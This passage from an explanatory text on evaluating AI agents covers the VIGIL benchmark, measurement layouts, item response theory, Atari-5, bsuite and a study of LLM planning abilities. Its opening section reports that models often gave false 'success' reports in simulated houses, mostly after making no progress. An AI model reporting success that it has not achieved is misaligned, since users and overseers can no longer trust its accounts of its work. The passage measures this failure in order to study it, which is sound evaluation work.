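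*Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) separates the two cases with VIGIL, a test of 20 models on 1,000 tasks in simulated houses. The agent sees only a first-person image and gets no signal that an action has worked. It must end each task with a report, such as "success" or "closed", and a program checks the report against the true state of the house. Each model gets one score for the share of tasks in which the house ends up in the right state, and another for the share in which the report is also correct.

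| Model | Right final state | Right state and correct report |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.7% | 56.4% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 40.4% | 37.1% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 39.9% | 17.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 25.2% | 21.1% |

Doubao and InternVL got the house into the right state almost equally often, but Doubao succeeded more than twice as often when success also required a report. InternVL reached the right state in 399 tasks, but in 201 of them it never reported and mostly kept walking around until it ran out of steps.

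A small difference between the two scores is not always a good sign. Claude Sonnet 4 lost only 4 points, but it made a false report in 69.9% of its tasks. It rarely got the house into the right state, so false reports could lower its score only slightly. The small generalisation gaps of the weakest agents in Obstacle Tower were misleading for the same reason.

Chen and colleagues then tested whether clumsy movement alone explained the reporting failures. They told the agents when an object was out of reach and when something was blocking their path, but not whether the task was complete. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate of reaching the right state rose by 13.9 points and its stricter score rose by 13.0 points, so it reported nearly all of its new achievements. InternVL bumped into obstacles much less often, but its stricter score rose by only 1.5 points, and it ran out of steps without reporting just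 as often as before.

The two scores are not fully independent, because a report ends the task. An agent that reports success too early loses its chance to finish, which also lowers its final-state score. Across the ten models that Chen and colleagues analysed most closely, between 65% and 88% of false success reports came when the agent had made no progress. With the extra signals, Claude Sonnet 4 worked for an average of 10.8 steps instead of 6.8, and the share of its tasks with false reports fell by 23 percentage points. But it reached the right state only 2.7 percentage points more often, so stopping too early was not its main problem.

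## Estimating abilities statistically from many tasks

Researchers can't always stop a game to question the agent or give it correct facts. Often they know only which tasks the agent passed and failed. If those tasks differ in how much vision, control or planning they demand, statistical methods can estimate each ability separately, even when no task tests one of them alone.

### Working back from three results

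Suppose an agent has to find a reward in an arena. A small reward is hard to see, and a distant one is hard to reach. For simplicity, assume the agent's vision and navigation are each either strong or weak. A strong ability meets an easy demand 95% of the time and a hard one 80% of the time. For a weak ability, the figures are 80% and 20%. The agent needs both abilities on every task, so its chance of success is the product of the two probabilities.

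The agent fails to get a large reward far away (task A), gets a small reward nearby (task B), and fails to get a small reward far away (task C).

| Profile | Chance of passing A | Chance of passing B | Chance of passing C | Chance of these three results | Probability of the profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong vision, strong navigation | 76% | 76% | 64% | 6.6% | 10% |
| Strong vision, weak navigation | 19% | 64% | 16% | 43.5% | 63% |
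| Weak vision, strong navigation | 64% | 19% | 16% | 5.7% | 8% |
| Weak vision, weak navigation | 16% | 16% | 4% | 12.9% | 19% |

The fifth column multiplies the chances of failing A, passing B and failing C. If the four profiles were equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives the last column by dividing each product by their total. The agent probably sees well and navigates badly.

The failure on Task C alone would leave "strong vision, weak navigation" and "weak vision, strong navigation" equally likely, at 28% each. Tasks A and B separate them because A depends more on navigation and B more on vision, although both tasks need both abilities. If the agent got the same results on three more tasks like these, the probability of the most likely profile would rise to 89%.

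### Measurement layouts

Burden and colleagues do the same thing with abilities that can take any value in a range. They call their kind of model a measurement layout. It has four parts:

- Task features describe what each task demands, such as the distance to the reward.
- The ability profile contains the agent's abilities, its biases (such as a habit of turning right), and a noise level for anything the model leaves out.
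- Linking functions are formulas that turn the features and the profile into a chance of success.
- Bayesian inference starts with a wide range of possible profiles and works out which of them fit the agent's results. This gives an estimate of each ability and a standard deviation that shows how uncertain it is.

They first tried the method on the Animal-AI Olympics, a contest in which agents search for rewards in a three-dimensional arena. They used 69 of the simpler tasks and the results of 68 agents, whose designs they did not know. The linking functions use the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), which rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when x is 0:

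- Navigation success = σ(navigation ability − distance × (1 + behind/2) + side effect)
- Visual success = σ(visual ability − smallness of the reward)

The variable "behind" is 1 if the reward starts behind the agent, 0.5 if it is to one side and 0 if it is in front. The effect of side is positive when the reward is on the side the agent favours and negative when it is on the other. The chance of passing the task is the chance of navigation success times the chance of visual success, mixed with a constant in proportion to the noise level.

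Suppose an agent has a navigation ability of 3, a visual ability of 1.5, and no bias or noise. A reward 2 units straight ahead with a smallness of 0.5 gives σ(1) × σ(1), or a 53% chance of success. If the same reward starts behind the agent, the distance counts as 3, and the chance falls to σ(0) × σ(1), or 37%. The abilities have the same units as the demands, so a navigation ability of 3 means that the agent has a 50% chance of reaching a reward 3 units straight ahead if it sees the reward.

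The published formulas can't be quite right for the best agents. Visual ability has a maximum of 1.9, so even with the largest reward the chance of visual success is at most σ(1.9), or 87%. Yet five agents passed 99% of the tasks. Either the researchers' program applies a scaling that the formulas omit, or the model underestimates strong agents.

### What the contest agents' profiles showed

Agents with similar success rates sometimes had quite different profiles. The table gives the estimates with their standard deviations:

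| Agent | Tasks passed | Navigation (0 to 5.3) | Vision (0 to 1.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Juohmaru | 54% | 2.50 ± 1.08 | 0.92 ± 0.44 |
| AirbrainNM | 54% | 1.50 ± 0.70 | 1.32 ± 0.40 |
| ocorcoll-AI | 39% | 1.65 ± 0.90 | 0.31 ± 0.27 |
| cocel | 36% | 0.25 ± 0.24 | 1.07 ± 0.51 |

The estimates show a fairly convincing contrast between cocel, which seems to see better than it moves, and ocorcoll-AI, which seems to have the opposite problem. Juohmaru and AirbrainNM may not differ, because the gap between their estimates is smaller than the uncertainty. With only 69 pass-or-fail results per agent, a layout can suggest where to look for a weakness but can't establish small differences.

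Burden and colleagues report that navigation and vision were correlated across the 68 agents, though they give no coefficient. The 15 agents that passed at least 90% of the tasks all had high estimates for both. The agent ice-play passed 4% of the tasks and had estimates close to zero for both. But an agent that barely moves will fail almost everything however well it sees, so its low visual estimate is weak evidence of poor vision. Another 11 agents all passed 26% of the tasks and had nearly identical profiles. If some of them were copies of one design, the correlation counts that design several times.

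To test the model's predictions, the researchers set aside a fifth of the tasks, estimated each agent's profile from the rest, and predicted the missing results. They repeated this 15 times. They scored the predictions with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted chance of a pass and the outcome (1 for a pass, 0 for a failure), so lower is better. The model beat a simple rule that always predicted the agent's overall success rate, but only for agents that passed between about 20% and 70% of the tasks. An agent that passes nearly every task has little variation in its results for the model to explain.

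### Thirty agents with known weaknesses

Nobody knows the true abilities of the contest agents, so good predictions can't show that the profiles are correct. Burden and colleagues therefore invented 30 agents and simulated their results on 2,188 tasks about object permanence, the understanding that a hidden object still exists. One team designed the agents, and a second team, which did not know the designs, estimated seven abilities for each: object permanence, memory, vision, and coping with flat ground, ramps, platforms and lava.

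The second team described about three quarters of the agents correctly. It did best with agents that had one clear weakness. The team correctly identified lava as the problem for Agent 6, which passed 95% of tasks without lava and 10% with it. The layout's Brier score for this agent was 0.067, against 0.250 for the rule that uses only the overall success rate. The layout predicted better than the rule for 21 of the 30 agents, equally well for four and worse for five.

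The method failed with two agents that the designers called fraudsters. The second team concluded that both understood hidden objects, but neither had object permanence. The agents went to wherever they had last seen the reward, which is enough to pass nearly every task. Only 36 of the 2,188 tasks could reveal this, because in those the reward changed direction after it went out of sight.

Agent 23 could find hidden rewards in one family of tasks, where the reward drops behind one of several barriers, but not in the others. The layout had no feature for the family of task, and every other task with a hidden reward happened to contain platforms, so the model wrongly attributed the failures to platforms and to a lack of object permanence. Its predictions for agent 23 still had a Brier score of 0.012, the best for any of the 30 agents, because the new tasks came from the same collection, in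 which platforms and failure went together. Accurate predictions are therefore weak evidence that the abilities in a profile are labelled correctly.

### Demands that always come together

Real benchmarks often have the problem that made the model wrong about agent 23. *Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) applied measurement layouts to the Melting Pot contest, which tests how agents interact with unfamiliar partners. The organisers had labelled 51 scenarios according to which of 16 cooperative demands each one made. Three of the labels (choosing partners, time pressure and ostracism) applied to exactly the same scenarios, so no statistical method could separate the corresponding abilities. Tešić and colleagues removed duplicate labels and those that were not associated with lower scores, which left seven.

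Unlike the ranking, the layouts still showed that the highest-scoring entries did especially well in scenarios without these cooperative demands. The contest's winner had also used fixed rules written for particular environments. Its score was therefore poor evidence that it could cooperate.

Layouts do not always predict better than simpler tools. In another contest, described in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025), layouts predicted agents' scores about as well as linear regression and worse than XGBoost, a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees. XGBoost doesn't produce an ability profile, though, so the choice depends on whether the researcher wants to predict scores or explain them.

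Using far more data does not remove the problem of overlapping demands. For *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026), Prunty, Tešić and colleagues built a set of 19,535 text questions. Two language models rated how heavily each question drew on each of 18 abilities, using a technique from *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025). The researchers dropped two abilities because the raters did not agree about them, then had to merge the remaining 16 into eight because difficult questions tended to demand many abilities at once. Every question demanded some language ability, but 97% demanded it at one of the two lowest levels, so the set provides little evidence about the limits of a model's language ability.

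Prunty and colleagues also relaxed the assumption that abilities multiply. Their formula has an adjustable setting that ranges from averaging an agent's surpluses and shortfalls to counting only the worst shortfall. For an agent 2 units above the demand on one ability and 2 units below it on another, averaging gives a 50% chance of success, counting only the shortfall gives 12%, and a setting in between gives 21%. The adjustable setting suits a game like Obstacle Tower, where a thorough search can partly replace planning but an agent cannot open a locked door without a key.

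### Methods that compare many agents

A measurement layout can profile a single agent because the researcher specifies what each task demands. Older methods infer those demands from the performance of a whole population of agents.

Factor analysis takes a table of many agents' scores on many tasks and estimates a few hidden factors that would explain why some scores rise and fall together. If one factor drives two tests with strengths of 0.8 and 0.7, their scores should have a correlation of 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. The researcher then has to decide what the factor represents. Burden and colleagues object to treating such factors as abilities, and Kearns's finding that they often reflect a language model's size supports the objection. Because vision and navigation were correlated among the Animal-AI agents, a factor analysis of their scores might well yield one ability where the layout has two.

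Item response theory gives each task its own difficulty. In a common version, the chance that an agent with ability θ passes a task is 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b))), where b is the task's difficulty and a is its discrimination, which measures how sharply the task separates strong agents from weak ones. An agent one unit above a task's difficulty passes it 88% of the time if a is 2, but only 62% of the time if a is 0.5. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2018), in *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks*, applied this by treating each Atari game as a test question and each agent as a student. The fitting procedure starts with guessed abilities, estimates the difficulties from them, re-estimates the abilities, and repeats. A negative value of a is a warning sign, because better agents do worse on that game.

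Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo point out that these estimates may change when the set of agents changes. In the Animal-AI layout, by contrast, a reward 3 units away has a distance of 3 whichever agents are tested.

*Atari-5* (Aitchison, Sweetser and Hutter, 2022) predicts an algorithm's overall score without trying to name any abilities. It used published results for 62 algorithms to find the five Atari games that best predict an algorithm's median score on all 57. These were Battle Zone, Double Dunk, Name This Game, Phoenix and Q*bert, which gave estimates within about 10% of the true median. Using one game gave an error of about 27%, and using ten reduced it to 7%.

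The five games work so well because scores on many of the 57 games are correlated. The most strongly correlated pair was Alien and Ms. Pac-Man, which have very similar rules. The 57 scores therefore contain far fewer than 57 independent pieces of information. The correlations could come from shared abilities or from some algorithms having had much more training.

The method can miss rare skills. An algorithm that improved only at Montezuma's Revenge would keep the same Atari-5 score. The five games were poor predictors of scores on games where rewards are hard to find. Many algorithms did no better than random play on those games, so their results gave the method little information about the skills required.

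Aitchison and colleagues tested the formula on four algorithms from a later paper. Its estimates were 13% to 26% too low, but it ranked the algorithms correctly except for swapping one neighbouring pair. It is therefore safer for comparing algorithms under the same conditions than for estimating their actual scores.

### One small experiment for each ability

Researchers can avoid much of this statistical work by designing tests that barely mix abilities. *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Doron and colleagues, 2019) introduced a set of such tests, called bsuite. Each test runs in under half an hour on an ordinary processor, and most get steadily harder so that researchers can see where an agent starts to fail.

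In the memory test, the agent sees one of two signals at the first step and has to report it after a delay. DQN, which has no memory in this setup, could not learn the task when the delay was longer than one step. An agent with recurrent memory did well up to 30 steps and then dropped to chance, because its training method passed corrections back through only 30 steps.

The exploration test is a square grid in which the agent earns the main reward only by moving right at every step, and receives a small penalty each time it does. On a grid of 20 rows, random play would find the reward about once in a million attempts. Only one of three agents, which was designed to explore, learned to solve the large grids.

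Such tests could have helped explain the stall on floor 5 of Obstacle Tower. Researchers who suspected a lack of memory could have checked in minutes whether the agent could remember anything. Osband and colleagues describe a similar use. If an agent meant to explore better does no better in a large game, a researcher can't tell whether it still explores badly or whether exploration was never the bottleneck. A small test helps to settle this.

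The tests do not isolate abilities perfectly. Osband and colleagues label the test of balancing a pole on a cart with three different issues, and they list the memory test under credit assignment, the problem of linking a reward to a much earlier action. An agent may also remember one signal in an empty corridor but forget a door in a tower full of textures and moving platforms.

The five approaches need different data and rest on different assumptions:

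| Method | Data | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement layouts | One agent's results on many varied tasks | The researcher has listed the demands that matter, and they vary separately |
| Factor analysis | Many agents' scores on many tasks | Scores rise in a straight line with each factor, and the factors have the right names |
| Item response theory | Many agents' passes and failures | A more able agent is more likely to pass, and the sample resembles the agents of interest |
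| Atari-5 | Many algorithms' published scores | New algorithms have similar patterns of strengths, and the game settings stay the same |
| bsuite | One agent's results on small tests | Each test isolates an ability that works the same way in larger games |

### Is planning one ability?

All these methods can mislead if they treat several abilities as one. Burden and colleagues used a single navigation ability in their first study and four in their second. Planning may also need to be split, according to a study of language models that involved no images or movement.

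Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, gave models 1,040 written planning problems of eight kinds. The models came from three families and had up to 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). They then fitted versions of item response theory with one to four abilities, both additive and multiplicative, and chose the one with two abilities that multiply.

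One ability, called operational reasoning, covers questions such as whether an action is possible now and what the situation will be afterwards. The other, structural enumeration, covers questions about the whole range of possibilities, such as whether any sequence of actions could lead to a given situation. Operational reasoning improved in larger models and when models reasoned step by step, while structural enumeration barely changed. A single planning score would have risen with model size and hidden the lack of improvement in structural enumeration.

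Part of the statistical case for two abilities over one is weak. One of the researchers' criteria, the Bayesian information criterion, penalises each extra parameter by the logarithm of the sample size. Their published values match a sample size of nine, and with ten or more the same figures would favour a single ability. A better argument is that the two-ability model predicted held-out answers slightly more accurately than the single-ability model, at 86.1% against 84.7%.

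Huang and colleagues also ran an experiment much like oracle perception. When they gave one model a correct list of the reachable situations, its accuracy on questions about reaching a situation rose from 57% to 70%. When the model had to write a program to produce the list itself, accuracy fell to 35%. This suggests that the model could use the list but not produce it. But correct information did not help with questions about facts that must come true in every successful plan, where accuracy went from 54% to 52%. The researchers class both kinds of question as structural enumeration, which may therefore not be a single ability either.

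Planning in Obstacle Tower might divide in a similar way. Seeing that one more push will trap a block in a corner resembles operational reasoning, while working out that no route reaches the exit without the key resembles structural enumeration. It is unclear whether an agent that learns from pixels has two such abilities, because the evidence comes from text and fairly small language models.

### What Obstacle Tower would have to record

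A measurement layout for the tower could give the chance of passing a room as σ(vision − v) × σ(control − c) × σ(planning − p), where v, c and p are the room's demands on each ability. The visual demand might depend on the contrast between a key and the floor, the control demand on the width of a gap or the speed of a platform, and the planning demand on the number of rooms between a key and its door. To fit the model, researchers would need a record of these features for every room the agent entered, and of whether it passed or, if not, whether it fell, met an enemy or ran out of time.

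Ordinary climbs are poor data for estimating abilities. Keys, puzzles, bigger rooms and new themes all appear as the agent climbs, so their demands rise together, as they did in Prunty and colleagues' questions. Each attempt also ends at the first failure. Nichol's winning agent finished 97 floors in five attempts but failed at most five times, which is very little evidence about its weaknesses.

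A better design would start the agent on many separate floors and vary the demands independently. Some floors would have a long trip to fetch a key but no hard jumps, others would have hard jumps but no locked doors, and both kinds would appear in several themes. The separate settings in version 2.0 would allow part of this. Researchers could estimate each agent's abilities on its training towers and again on new ones. If the estimate for vision fell and the one for planning did not, they would know that vision had failed to generalise. They could check beforehand whether the chosen floors can separate the abilities by testing simulated agents with known weaknesses, like those of Burden and colleagues.

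*Obstacle Tower Without Human Demonstrations* took a step toward estimating separate abilities by measuring success on one hard key puzzle in each theme, but it did not fit a model of them. The researchers who applied measurement layouts to Animal-AI, Melting Pot, Concordia and written questions did not include Obstacle Tower. Unity published only the average number of floors for each contest entry, which is too little data to fit such a model afterwards.
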